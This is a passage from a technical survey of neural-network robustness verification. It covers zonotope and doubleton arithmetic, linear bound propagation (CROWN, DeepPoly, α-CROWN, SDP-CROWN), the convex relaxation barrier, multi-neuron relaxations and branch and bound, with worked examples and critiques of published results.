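Athavale and colleagues analyze a network that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1. The true output range is [0, 2], and interval arithmetic gives [0, 3]. With DeepZ's formula, the output is 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, which gives [0, 2.5]. Their printed example uses 0.5 instead of 0.25 for both the offset and the new coefficient at the unstable neuron. The resulting bound is still sound, but it is [0, 3], the same as the interval bound.

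A loose range for a single neuron can also loosen the bounds in later layers. In the earlier example, ReLU(z) + 0.1 is always positive, but its affine form ranges over [−0.033, 0.5]. A verifier that relies on that range would treat a following ReLU as unstable and add an unnecessary error. Since affine and interval arithmetic are both sound, the verifier can also compute the interval bounds, [0.1, 0.5], and use the tighter bound on each side.

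### The growing number of symbols

DeepZ adds one noise symbol for every unstable neuron, and each symbol is another column that all later layers must multiply. A larger perturbation usually makes more neurons unstable, so the running time depends on the size of the perturbation as well as on the network. On a convolutional network for MNIST with 34,688 hidden neurons, trained to be certifiable, Singh and colleagues certified 97% of the test cases at ε = 0.1, taking 5 seconds each on average, and 37% at ε = 0.3, taking 17 seconds. For networks with sigmoid or tanh functions, which are curved everywhere, DeepZ adds a symbol at every neuron whose input can vary, and the time hardly changes with ε. The largest network tested had 88,500 hidden neurons. At ε = 0.1, DeepZ certified 97% of the test cases on it and took 133 seconds per image.

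A correlated input set, such as a brightness change, helps here too because it starts with one column instead of thousands. It also gives the neurons narrower ranges than the full box does, so fewer of them are likely to be unstable.

When a zonotope has too many generators, a verifier can enclose it in one with fewer. *RAZeR* (2026) describes two common methods: putting a box around some of the generators, or absorbing them into the ones that remain. Suppose the zonotope for two neurons has the generators (1, 1), (0.1, −0.05), (0.02, 0.03) and (0.04, 0.01). Boxing the last three means adding up their absolute values in each coordinate, which gives (0.16, 0) and (0, 0.09). This reduces the number of generators from four to three, keeps the large shared movement (1, 1), and limits the wrapping effect to the small generators that were boxed.

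How much precision is lost to reduction depends on how often the zonotope is reduced. An experiment in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* repeatedly passes a zonotope through the same eight-layer network, using each output as the next input and reducing the zonotope after every pass. Allowing 200 generators per dimension instead of 20 made the enclosure after 20 passes about ten times smaller. Going from 100 to 200 changed little, so the remaining looseness probably came from the nonlinear functions. *RAZeR* criticizes the usual reduction rules because they depend only on how tightly the new zonotope fits at the current step. Its method chooses whether to box or absorb each generator, taking into account how the set will develop in later steps.

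### Doubletons

Doubleton arithmetic keeps the number of error directions fixed from the start. It comes from the rigorous solution of differential equations, where wrapping is an old problem, and Krukowski and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. A doubleton is a set of points

x + Cr + Qq,

where r and q each range over a box. The term Cr carries the linear effect of the input, and Qq collects all the errors made so far, measured along the columns of Q.

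An affine layer with matrix L multiplies x, C and Q by L (and adds its bias to the centre), which is exact. At a nonlinear layer, one uses a linear approximation with matrix L and a box Δ that contains its error. A zonotope would now gain new columns. In doubleton arithmetic one chooses a new frame Q̃ and a matrix A with Q̃A = I, and expresses old and new errors together in that frame:

LQq + δ = Q̃(ALQq + Aδ), for every δ in Δ.

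The box for the bracket on the right becomes the new q. Terms can cancel only if ALQ is multiplied out before it is applied to the box. A QR decomposition gives a good choice of Q̃. It factors LQ into an orthogonal matrix Q̃ and a triangular matrix R, and A is the transpose of Q̃. The errors are still enclosed in a box, but the box can rotate with the layer, so wrapping grows far more slowly than when the sides must stay parallel to the axes.

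A doubleton is thus a zonotope whose error generators are enclosed in a box, in a rotated frame, after every nonlinear layer. This requires repeatedly multiplying and factorising dense matrices. The computation time grows as n³, where n is the width of the largest hidden layer.

### How tight affine arithmetic is in practice

Krukowski and colleagues compared the two methods with IBP on small, medium and large convolutional networks for MNIST. They also tested the small network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). For Digits, which has 1,797 tiny images of handwritten numerals, they used a network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons. To get difficult inputs, they drew line segments between images of different classes and picked a point near the decision boundary on each segment. They placed a box around each point, bounded the network's output probabilities over it, and recorded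 the width of the widest interval. A width of 1 gives no information, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

IBP soon reached that width, but affine arithmetic did not. Doubleton arithmetic gave nearly the same intervals as affine arithmetic, but it was too slow for the larger networks and took unacceptably long even for the small network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic. Its advantage over IBP shrank as the networks were trained with IBP on larger perturbations, which is consistent with the finding that such training makes intervals tight. The methods ranked the same when half the pixels of an image had been set to zero.

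To check how tight the bounds were, they also ran the network on 1,000 random points in each box and took the smallest box around the outputs. Affine arithmetic came close to this on the medium and large networks. A close match suggests that the bounds are tight, but a large gap may be due to the sampling, because random points rarely come near the extremes of a high-dimensional box. Suppose an output depends linearly on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, with independent normal weights of standard deviation σ. The true radius of the output's range is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 626εσ. The output at a uniformly random point has a standard deviation of only about 16εσ, and the largest deviation among 1,000 points is typically a little over three times that, or 52εσ. Sampling would therefore find only about a twelfth of the true range.

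The plots use a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold difference can look small beside the gap to IBP. They support the claim that affine arithmetic is far tighter than IBP, but they don't establish how close it comes to the optimum. The experiments also measured output widths instead of certified accuracy and did not include DeepZ, so they cannot show whether the squared slope is an improvement.

### Rounding error

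Rounding error may make a computed bound slightly too tight to count as a proof. Krukowski and colleagues ran their experiments with a library that controls this error. They wrote that, to their knowledge, their approach was the first to do so and obtain guaranteed bounds.

DeepZ accounted for rounding errors six years earlier. Rounding a coefficient up does not always give a safe bound, because the noise symbol it multiplies may be negative. Singh and colleagues therefore replace every coefficient in an affine form with a small interval, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up. They also add an allowance for the fact that a computer's sums depend on the order of the terms. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) also uses intervals as coefficients, in a verifier based on linear bounds, and reports that this doubles the memory and more than doubles the number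 of arithmetic operations. The later claim to be first is therefore wrong, since both verifiers came before it. These methods make the proof valid only for a network computed in exact arithmetic, so the warning by Szász and colleagues about deployed networks applies to DeepZ too.

### Polynomial zonotopes

An affine form can record only linear dependence. Affine arithmetic replaces e₁² with 0.5 + 0.5e₂, where e₂ is a new symbol, and so loses the dependence on e₁. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the symbols, such as e₁² or e₁e₂, each with its own generator. It can still represent errors with symbols that each appear in only one linear term. The nonlinear terms allow the set to be curved. For example, the pairs (e₁, e₁²) form an arc of a parabola. A polynomial zonotope describes this arc exactly, while the affine form above replaces it with a rectangle.

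*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) argues that convex sets are often too coarse for verification because the output sets of neural networks have complicated shapes. Curved bounds can also follow the ReLU more closely. For z = e₁, DeepZ's line 0.25 + 0.5e₁ has an error of up to 0.25, while the parabola 0.0625 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₁² has an error of at most 0.0625. However, the parabola's range is harder to compute. The range of an affine form can be found by adding up absolute values, but finding the exact minimum of a polynomial in many variables can take a great deal of computation.

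Powers and products arise when the weights are uncertain. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) studied analog neural networks, circuits that compute with electric currents instead of digital numbers. Small manufacturing differences change the effective weights, and because two process parameters account for most of the variation, the weights change together. For each of the 64 nominal values a weight can take, they ran circuit simulations and fitted a cubic polynomial in the two parameters, with a third symbol for the remaining variation. The two parameters affect every layer, so when an uncertain weight multiplies an uncertain activation, both depend on the same symbols. After two layers, the polynomials can reach degree six. Plain affine forms would have to replace every term above degree one with an independent error.

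They compared the method with 1,000 random simulations of the whole circuit for each input. The columns marked σ give the share of test inputs certified when each of the two parameters may deviate by the number of standard deviations in the column heading. The enclosed share is for three standard deviations.

| Network | Simulation time | Verification time | Samples enclosed | Nominal accuracy | 1σ | 2σ | 3σ |
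|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 5,480 s | 9.5 s | 99.08% | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris | 866 s | 1.2 s | 98.01% | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 29,593 s | 1.8 s | 97.77% | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 84,409 s | 3.4 s | 99.51% | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |

The time saved is large even counting the 12 minutes it takes to fit the polynomials once. But the networks are tiny. The fully connected one for MNIST has ten hidden neurons and works on images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues attribute the small size to the circuits, whose variations become too large for useful predictions even in networks of a few layers.

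The guarantee holds only for the fitted model and the chosen parameter ranges, and some simulated circuits fall outside these. If both parameters are normally distributed, they both stay within three standard deviations in at least 99.4% of circuits, so the 97.77% for MNIST suggests that the polynomials or the range of the third symbol also fail to capture some of the variation. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues also conclude from the 2σ column that about 95% of manufactured circuits would be usable, but that figure applies to a single parameter. If the two parameters are independent, both stay within two standard deviations in only about 91% of circuits.

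To test whether the higher powers matter, they repeated the analysis with ordinary zonotopes, for which they had to limit the polynomials to degree one. On an example from the Iris data, they could prove the classification correct with the polynomial zonotope, but the ordinary zonotope was so much larger that it crossed the decision boundary. They show this for only one input, so it is unclear how often ordinary zonotopes, which need less computation, would have been enough.

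## Linear bounds expressed in the input variables

A zonotope describes all the neurons of a layer together, but it needs a new noise symbol for every unstable neuron. An alternative is to keep two linear functions of the input for each neuron, a lower bound and an upper bound on its value. The symbolic intervals of Wang and colleagues did this in the steering example, where the two functions were identical because no ReLU was unstable. Later methods extend the idea to unstable neurons and work backwards from the margin to the input. According to *SDP-CROWN*, many of the highest-ranked programs in the annual neural network verification competition rely on such bounds.

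### Two lines for each ReLU

Suppose the input z of an unstable neuron ranges over [l, u]. The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), as in DeepZ, and has slope λ = u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l).

Every α in [0, 1] gives a sound lower line, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative, and these are the values the ReLU returns. Outside this range, the line rises above the ReLU on one side of zero. For example, a slope of 1.2 gives 1.2 at z = 1, where the ReLU returns 1, and a slope of −0.2 gives 0.2 at z = −1, where the ReLU returns 0.

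*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which lets the two lines have different slopes. Its predecessor, Fast-Lin, required them to be parallel, as DeepZ does. Allowing different slopes let CROWN certify perturbations up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could. CROWN also handles curved functions such as the sigmoid, using tangents and chords as the lines.

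*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepPoly soon afterwards. DeepPoly uses the same upper line and a lower line with a slope of either 0 or 1. The region between the lines is a triangle with area u(u − l)/2 for slope 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for slope 1. DeepPoly chooses the slope that gives the smaller area, so the slope is 0 when u ≤ −l. Both lower bounds are valid, and keeping both would describe the ReLU more closely, but the number of constraints could then multiply from layer to layer.

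### Substituting backwards

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the margin

m = 1.5 + ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), with z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂.

z₁ ranges over [−3, 3] and z₂ over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. The true minimum of m is 1, at x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 1. IBP gives a lower bound of 1.5 + 0 − 2 = −0.5, which is too low to prove that m is positive.

To bound m from below, we replace each ReLU by a line that can only lower the result. ReLU(z₁) has a positive coefficient, so it gets its lower line, αz₁. ReLU(z₂) has a negative coefficient, so it gets its upper line, 0.5z₂ + 1. This gives

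m ≥ 0.5 + αz₁ − 0.5z₂.

Substituting the formulas for z₁ and z₂ leads back to the input:

m ≥ 0.5 + (2α − 0.5)x₁ + (α − 0.5)x₂.

Each input affects the margin along two paths, and the effects partly cancel when we collect the coefficients. We then minimise the resulting linear function over the input set, a step called concretisation. On the box, we set each input to the endpoint of its range that gives the lower value, so the bound is 0.5 − |2α − 0.5| − |α − 0.5|.

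A deeper network needs more rounds of the same procedure, which is called back-substitution. At each layer, one checks the sign of every coefficient, inserts the matching line, and multiplies by the weight matrix to reach the previous layer. For a network with over 10,000 neurons, Zhang and colleagues report a certified bound in about one minute on a single processor core.

### Optimising the lower slope

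In the example, the two slopes that DeepPoly allows have equal areas. It takes 0 in a tie, but neither slope proves the property:

| Lower slope α for z₁ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 (DeepPoly) | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (parallel lines, as in DeepZ) | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 |
| True minimum | 1 |

A slope of 0.25 works because it removes x₁ from the formula. A rule based on z₁ alone could not find this slope, because the slope depends on the weights that lead to z₂.

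Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore treat all the lower slopes as variables. At each step, their method, now known as α-CROWN, computes the bound and its gradient with respect to the slopes, moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearer endpoint. Every slope in this range gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time, and a poor search only makes the bound looser. (Their printed formula for the lower bound has a minimum over the slopes where it should have a maximum.) *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* reports that each step takes one full backward pass and describes DeepPoly as the case with no steps.

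A natural alternative is a linear program, which keeps both lower lines, 0 and z, for every unstable neuron and finds the best bound they allow. In the example, this bound is again 0.25, and the rest of the gap to 1 comes from bounding each ReLU separately. In general, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program if both use the same ranges [l, u] for the hidden neurons.

But α-CROWN can also improve those ranges, which depend on the slopes in earlier layers. The linear program keeps them fixed, because treating them as variables would make it nonlinear. In a test by Xu and colleagues, the linear program gave much tighter bounds than α-CROWN did before optimisation, but α-CROWN's bounds soon became tighter. A new linear program built from the improved ranges was only slightly tighter than α-CROWN. Xu and colleagues also found the optimisation one or two orders of magnitude faster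 than solving a linear program, largely because it runs on graphics processors.

Optimising the slopes does not make the method complete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) lists α-CROWN, like IBP and CROWN, as sound but incomplete.

### Concretising over a correlated set

Back-substitution ends with a bound of the form a·x + c, where a holds one coefficient per input. For a given a and c, the input set matters only in the final minimisation. If x₀ is the original input, the minimum is a·x₀ + c less an amount that depends on the set:

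| Input set | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|
| Box, each coordinate within ε of x₀ | ε‖a‖₁ |
| Euclidean ball of radius ρ | ρ‖a‖₂ |
| x₀ + Gb, with every \|bᵢ\| ≤ 1 | ‖Gᵀa‖₁ |
| Ellipsoid with matrix S | √(aᵀSa) |

Here ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and ‖a‖₂ is the Euclidean length. The third set is a zonotope. Substituting x = x₀ + Gb gives a·x₀ + c + (Gᵀa)·b, and each bᵢ can independently take the sign that makes its term negative. For a brightness change of up to δ, we subtract δ|Σaᵢ|, compared with δΣ|aᵢ| on the enclosing box. The ratio of these two amounts has the same form as for a single neuron under IBP, but a now contains the coefficients for the whole network, so effects from different layers may already have cancelled.

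The ellipsoid consists of all x with (x − x₀)ᵀS⁻¹(x − x₀) ≤ 1. The diagonal entries of S are the squared half-widths in each coordinate, and the other entries describe how the coordinates vary together. Equivalently, the ellipsoid is the set of points x₀ + Rv, where RRᵀ = S and v has length at most 1. The minimum of a·Rv is −‖Rᵀa‖₂ = −√(aᵀSa), reached when v is the unit vector opposite to Rᵀa.

Suppose two pixels each have half-width s and a correlation of 0.9, so that S has s² on its diagonal and 0.9s² elsewhere. If the bound depends on their difference, a = (1, −1), and

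aᵀSa = s²(1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 1) = 0.2s².

For the ellipsoid, we subtract the square root of aᵀSa, about 0.45s. For the enclosing box, we subtract 2s, more than four times as much, because each pixel can move by s independently. If the bound depends on the sum of the pixels instead, a = (1, 1) and aᵀSa = 3.8s². We then subtract 1.95s for the ellipsoid and 2s for the box, so knowing the correlation barely tightens the bound.

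The gain depends on the direction of a relative to the shape of the set. This ellipse extends 1.38s along the diagonal where both pixels brighten together, but only 0.32s across it. A network that compares neighbouring pixels, for example to find edges, tends to have coefficients of opposite sign, so a points across the ellipse. In a network that responds to overall brightness, a points along the diagonal.

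Part of the gain comes from the round shape of the ellipse and would remain without correlation. A circle of radius s subtracts 1.41s for both the difference and the sum. Correlation lowers this to 0.45s for the difference but raises it to 1.95s for the sum. A network that adds its pixels is therefore harder to certify when they move together than when they move separately within a circle of the same half-width.

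For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, one can choose S = k²Σ, with k large enough that the ellipsoid contains, say, 95% of draws. With two pixels k is 2.45, so a standard deviation of 0.1 gives s = 0.245, and the difference between the pixels can fall by up to 0.11 on the ellipsoid and 0.49 on the box. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, k rises to about 57. One cannot simply shrink this ellipsoid, because a·x + c bounds the margin only on the set for which the hidden ranges are valid. Its size still seems wasteful, since any fixed linear function of the noise stays above its mean minus 1.64 standard deviations in 95% of draws.

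### The same set for the hidden layers

The upper line of an unstable ReLU depends on the range [l, u] of its input. For neurons beyond the first hidden layer, one can compute this range by treating the neuron as though it were the output, substituting back to the input and concretising. In DeepPoly's introductory example, one neuron adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are pixels between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4. Replacing the ReLUs with their upper lines gives x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, while the true maximum is 2.

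If the inputs are correlated, these hidden ranges must also come from the correlated set, or much of the benefit disappears. Consider again the two-pixel network with margin 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and a brightness change of up to 0.3. On the enclosing box, both differences range over [−0.6, 0.6], and each ReLU gets the upper line 0.5z + 0.3. The two differences add up to zero, so back-substitution gives

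m ≥ 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.1.

This bound contains no input variables, so minimising it over the brightness changes instead of the box gives the same value, and the proof fails. If we also compute the hidden ranges over the brightness changes, both differences are exactly zero, neither ReLU is unstable, and the bound equals the true value, 0.5. A range that is too wide raises the upper line and so worsens the constant c, and later concretisation cannot undo this loss of precision.

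The best slope also depends on the set. In the earlier example with slope α, suppose both inputs equal the same s between −1 and 1. The bound becomes 0.5 + (3α − 1)s. The slope 0.25, which was best for the box, still gives a minimum of 0.25, while α = 1/3 gives 0.5.

Running a backward pass for every hidden neuron takes a lot of computation. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) describe two combinations that need less because they use back-substitution only for the output. One takes the hidden ranges from IBP, which they found most efficient for training. However, IBP starts from a box, so these ranges don't benefit from correlation in the input set. The other carries linear bounds forward from the input, layer by layer, and concretises them over the actual input set, which preserves the correlation.

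### Parameters and words as inputs

The same paper presents auto_LiRPA, a program that applies these rules to almost any network. It treats a computation as a graph of operations and substitutes bounds backwards through the graph until only the starting nodes remain. A starting node can be an image, a network weight or the parameter of a perturbation, and each can have its own set of allowed values.

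To model a brightness change, one makes the shift s an input node and adds it to every pixel. Back-substitution through this addition sums the pixel coefficients aᵢ into a single coefficient Σaᵢ for s, which gives the same bound as the zonotope. With IBP, the added layer helps only if someone first merges it with the next layer by hand, but back-substitution merges them automatically. This is convenient because *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a successor to α-CROWN, defines the input set as a box. A zonotope x₀ + Gb fits that format if b becomes the input, but an ellipsoid doesn't because its parameters range over a ball.

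The weights can also be perturbed. Xu and colleagues trained small image classifiers to keep a provable upper bound on the loss low throughout a ball around the weights. With only 1% or 10% of the usual training data, these classifiers tended to be more accurate on new images than ordinarily trained ones. The researchers present this as a demonstration and do not rule out that a side effect of the training caused the improvement.

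Concretisation does not even require a continuous set. Suppose an attacker may replace up to δ words of a sentence by synonyms from fixed lists. The choices depend on each other through this budget, since replacing one word leaves fewer replacements for the rest. A network represents each word w as a vector e(w), so the linear bound has one term aᵢ·e(wᵢ) per word, plus a constant. Xu and colleagues find its minimum by dynamic programming, which builds the answer up word by word. Let g(i, j) be the lowest value of the constant and the first i terms when j of those words have changed. Then

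g(i, j) = min[ g(i − 1, j) + aᵢ·e(wᵢ), g(i − 1, j − 1) + min over synonyms w′ of aᵢ·e(w′) ].

The first option keeps word i, and the second replaces it with its worst synonym. The result is the smallest value for the whole sentence with at most δ replacements. Because the terms are added, this minimum comes from replacing the δ words whose worst synonyms lower the bound most. If the bound is 1.0 for the original sentence and the worst synonyms of its four words lower it by 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, two replacements leave 0.1 and the proof succeeds. Without the limit on replacements, all four words could change and the bound would be −0.3.

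They tested this on a Transformer trained in the ordinary way to tell positive from negative sentences. Its accuracy was 82.0% without substitutions. The table gives certified accuracy for different budgets.

| Method | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | 5 words | 6 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Forward linear bounds | 60.6% | 47.1% | 40.5% | 36.8% | 35.6% | 35.0% |
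| Forward, then backward for the output | 65.0% | 51.2% | 44.5% | 41.3% | 39.2% | 38.7% |

The IBP figures do not change with the budget because IBP gives every word its own interval, which allows all the words to change at once. But tracking the budget isn't always enough. None of the three methods certified more than 0.6% of the sentences for an ordinarily trained LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time.

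### When the ReLU lines lose the coupling

Even if one concretises the output and all the hidden ranges over the right set, the lines for each ReLU depend only on that neuron's own range. Consider −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the disc of radius 1 around zero. Each input ranges over [−1, 1], on the disc just as on the enclosing square, so each ReLU gets the upper line 0.5x + 0.5. The linear bound is

−0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1,

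and its minimum over the disc is −1.71. The true minimum is −1.41.

The constant −1 is looser than necessary on the disc. The difference between ReLU(x) and 0.5x is |x|/2, so the constant only has to cover (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2. This can reach 1 on the square, but on the disc |x₁| + |x₂| is at most √2, so a constant of −0.71 is enough. With this constant, the minimum over the disc is −1.41, which matches the true minimum. For n inputs, the sum of the absolute values can reach n on the box but only √n on the ball, so the constant shrinks in magnitude by a factor of √n.

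*SDP-CROWN* generalises this correction. It keeps the slopes from ordinary bound propagation and recomputes the constant for the ball. Let c be the coefficients on the ReLU outputs of a layer, g the slopes, and suppose that the layer's inputs z lie within a distance ρ of a centre ẑ. Then, for every λ > 0,

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ½[ λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ ],

where φᵢ is the smallest of cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ and 0. (This λ is a free parameter, not the slope of the upper line.) In the disc example, ẑ is zero and both entries of φ are −0.5. The constant is therefore −½(λ + 0.5/λ), which is highest at λ = 0.71, where it equals −0.71. Each layer needs only one such parameter, and the verifier optimises it together with the lower slopes.

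The formula comes from semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation that can represent products of neuron values and hence the coupling between them. Verifiers that solve the full semidefinite problem handle about n² such products for n neurons, their running time grows roughly as n³, and they become impractical above about 10,000 neurons. *SDP-CROWN* avoids this by working out most of the solution on paper. The proof that the constant improves by up to √n covers a single ReLU layer with the ball centred at zero. (One passage in the paper says "at least" √n, but the theorem gives this as the maximum.)

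The paper also works through a three-layer example in which ordinary bound propagation gives −2 and the new method gives −√2. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the ordinary calculation takes its hidden ranges from IBP. The two unstable neurons receive x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with the inputs in a disc of radius 1. These differences range over [−2, 2] on the enclosing square, which IBP uses, but only over [−√2, √2] on the disc. Ordinary bound propagation would therefore also give −√2 if it concretised the hidden ranges over the disc.

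The experiments used Euclidean balls around the first 200 test images. The table shows four of the nine networks. The percentages are certified accuracies, except for the accuracy under attack. β-CROWN is α-CROWN with splitting into cases added. The column "product of norms" refers to a very simple method that limits how far the output can move by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can lengthen a vector.

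| Network | Radius | Under attack | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Product of norms | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% | 36% | 29% | 32.5% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.3 | 84.5% | 0% | 16% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 55.5% | 7.5% | 20% | 39% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 47.5% | 63.5% |

On the largest network, which has about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image, compared with 47 for α-CROWN. On the small fully connected network, other methods certified more images than SDP-CROWN but took longer than its 2.5 seconds per image. β-CROWN certified 36% in about five minutes per image, and a verifier that solves a full semidefinite problem certified 53% in about 18 minutes.

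The networks used in the comparison with α-CROWN favour SDP-CROWN. The experimenters retrained all of them so that a change in the input cannot produce a larger change in the output. This keeps the product of norms small, and SDP-CROWN uses that product to find the radius ρ at each hidden layer. In an ordinarily trained network the product is usually far larger, and the hidden balls could become too big to help. The simple method is a fairer baseline because it also benefits from the retraining. SDP-CROWN beats it on all nine networks, by between 2.5 and 16.5 percentage points.

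A ball also poorly describes the output of a layer that stretches its input unevenly. In one of the paper's illustrations, a layer turns the unit disc into a slanted ellipse with half-axes of 1.62 and 0.62, and a ball containing it needs a radius of at least 1.62. The paper extends the formula to ellipsoids, but only to those whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, which cannot represent a correlation between two pixels. A correlated input ellipsoid has the form x₀ + Rv, where v lies in a ball, so one can represent it exactly by merging R into the first layer and treating v as the input. The balls at the hidden layers may still lose much of the correlation, however, and the published experiments do not test correlated ellipsoids.

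## Joint relaxations and splitting into cases

Linear bounds keep track of the inputs, but each unstable ReLU gets its own pair of lines, which don't capture how the neurons depend on one another. A verifier can recover some of that dependence by relaxing several neurons together. It can also split the problem into cases in which fewer neurons are unstable, and the strongest verifiers use both methods.

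### The convex barrier

The previous section bounded the sum of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs between −1 and 1. Subtract that sum from 2.5 to get a margin:

m = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

z₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1), and z₂ only at (1, −1). Their sum never exceeds 2, so m is at least 0.5. But the separate upper lines allow a sum of 3, which gives a bound of −0.5 on m, so the proof fails.

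Better lines would not help, because every sound convex relaxation of a single ReLU on [−2, 2] must contain the triangle with corners (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2), which is the smallest convex set around the ReLU's graph. At the input (1, 0), z₁ and z₂ both equal 1, so the true outputs are also 1. But the triangle's upper edge passes through (1, 1.5), so an output of 1.5 is allowed for each neuron. If both outputs are 1.5, the margin is −0.5, and only a constraint on the pair could rule out this combination.

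Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) named this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Separate relaxations can do no better than a linear program that uses a triangle for every unstable neuron and takes its hidden ranges from programs of the same kind. DeepZ, CROWN and α-CROWN can approach the value of this program but cannot improve on it. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to solve these programs exactly for MNIST and CIFAR networks. The exact solutions did little to close the gap between what existing verifiers could prove and what attacks could break, so a better choice of slopes would not have helped much either.

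Representing the correlation in the input set doesn't remove the barrier. Suppose two neurons both receive the same brightness shift s, between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The difference, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s), is always 0. At s = 0, however, each neuron's triangle relaxation allows any output from 0 to 0.5, so relaxing the neurons separately gives a range of [−0.5, 0.5] for the difference, even though both neurons share the variable s in the linear program.

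### Relaxing several neurons together

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019) relaxed small groups of neurons jointly in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. For a pair, the method first bounds z₁, z₂, their sum and their difference. In the example with the margin of 2.5, the sum is 2x₁ and the difference is 2x₂, so both lie in [−2, 2]. These bounds confine (z₁, z₂) to a diamond whose corners lie on the axes at distance 2 from the origin.

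The axes cut the diamond into four parts. Within each part the signs of z₁ and z₂ are fixed, so both ReLUs are linear and one can compute the outputs exactly. The joint relaxation is the smallest convex set that contains the results from all four parts. It satisfies

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2,

which gives the true minimum margin, 0.5. The same procedure also solves the brightness example. There the difference between the two neurons' inputs is always 0, so the joint relaxation forces their outputs to be equal.

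A group of k neurons can have 2ᵏ combinations of signs, so verifiers keep groups small. Even then, 100 unstable neurons form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so a verifier can track only some of the dependences.

The inequality above is an example of a cutting plane, a linear constraint that holds for every real input but cuts off part of the relaxed set. To use it in bound propagation, write y₁ and y₂ for the two ReLU outputs. Since y₁ + y₂ − 2 is never positive, adding a multiple of it can only lower the margin:

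m ≥ 2.5 − y₁ − y₂ + β(y₁ + y₂ − 2) for every β ≥ 0.

With β = 1, the outputs cancel and the right-hand side is 0.5. GCP-CROWN, a component of the verifier α,β-CROWN, handles general cutting planes this way and optimises their multipliers. The corrected constant in *SDP-CROWN* also passes the barrier, because it depends on all the neurons in a layer at once.

If a network has only one hidden layer, relaxing all its neurons together gives the exact minimum. A linear function attains its minimum over a convex hull at one of the original points, and those points are real outputs of the layer. With more layers this argument breaks down. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let the first layer compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). One of the two is always zero, so the possible pairs form an L. The convex hull fills in the L and includes (0.5, 0.5). Now let the next layer compute the smaller of the two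 values,

min(h₁, h₂) = h₁ − ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

The true result is always 0, but every convex relaxation of the first layer's output allows 0.5. Relaxing both layers together can avoid this error, but not if enough layers between them pass h₁ and h₂ through unchanged.

In later work on the expressiveness of multi-neuron relaxations, Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove more generally that any convex relaxation that jointly covers a fixed number of neurons and layers, however large, is inexact for some ReLU networks. They also prove that multi-neuron relaxations become exact if one adds a polynomial number of suitable ReLUs to the network or divides the input set into suitable convex pieces. Two pieces are enough in the example. For x ≥ 0, h₂ is zero, for x ≤ 0, h₁ is zero, and in both cases the relaxation returns exactly 0.

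### Splitting on the sign of a ReLU

Branch and bound makes such divisions automatically. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin, and if the bound is not positive, it splits the problem into two cases and bounds each. It keeps splitting the unproved cases until every case has a positive bound or it finds a counterexample. The cases together cover the whole input set, so positive bounds on all of them prove the original property.

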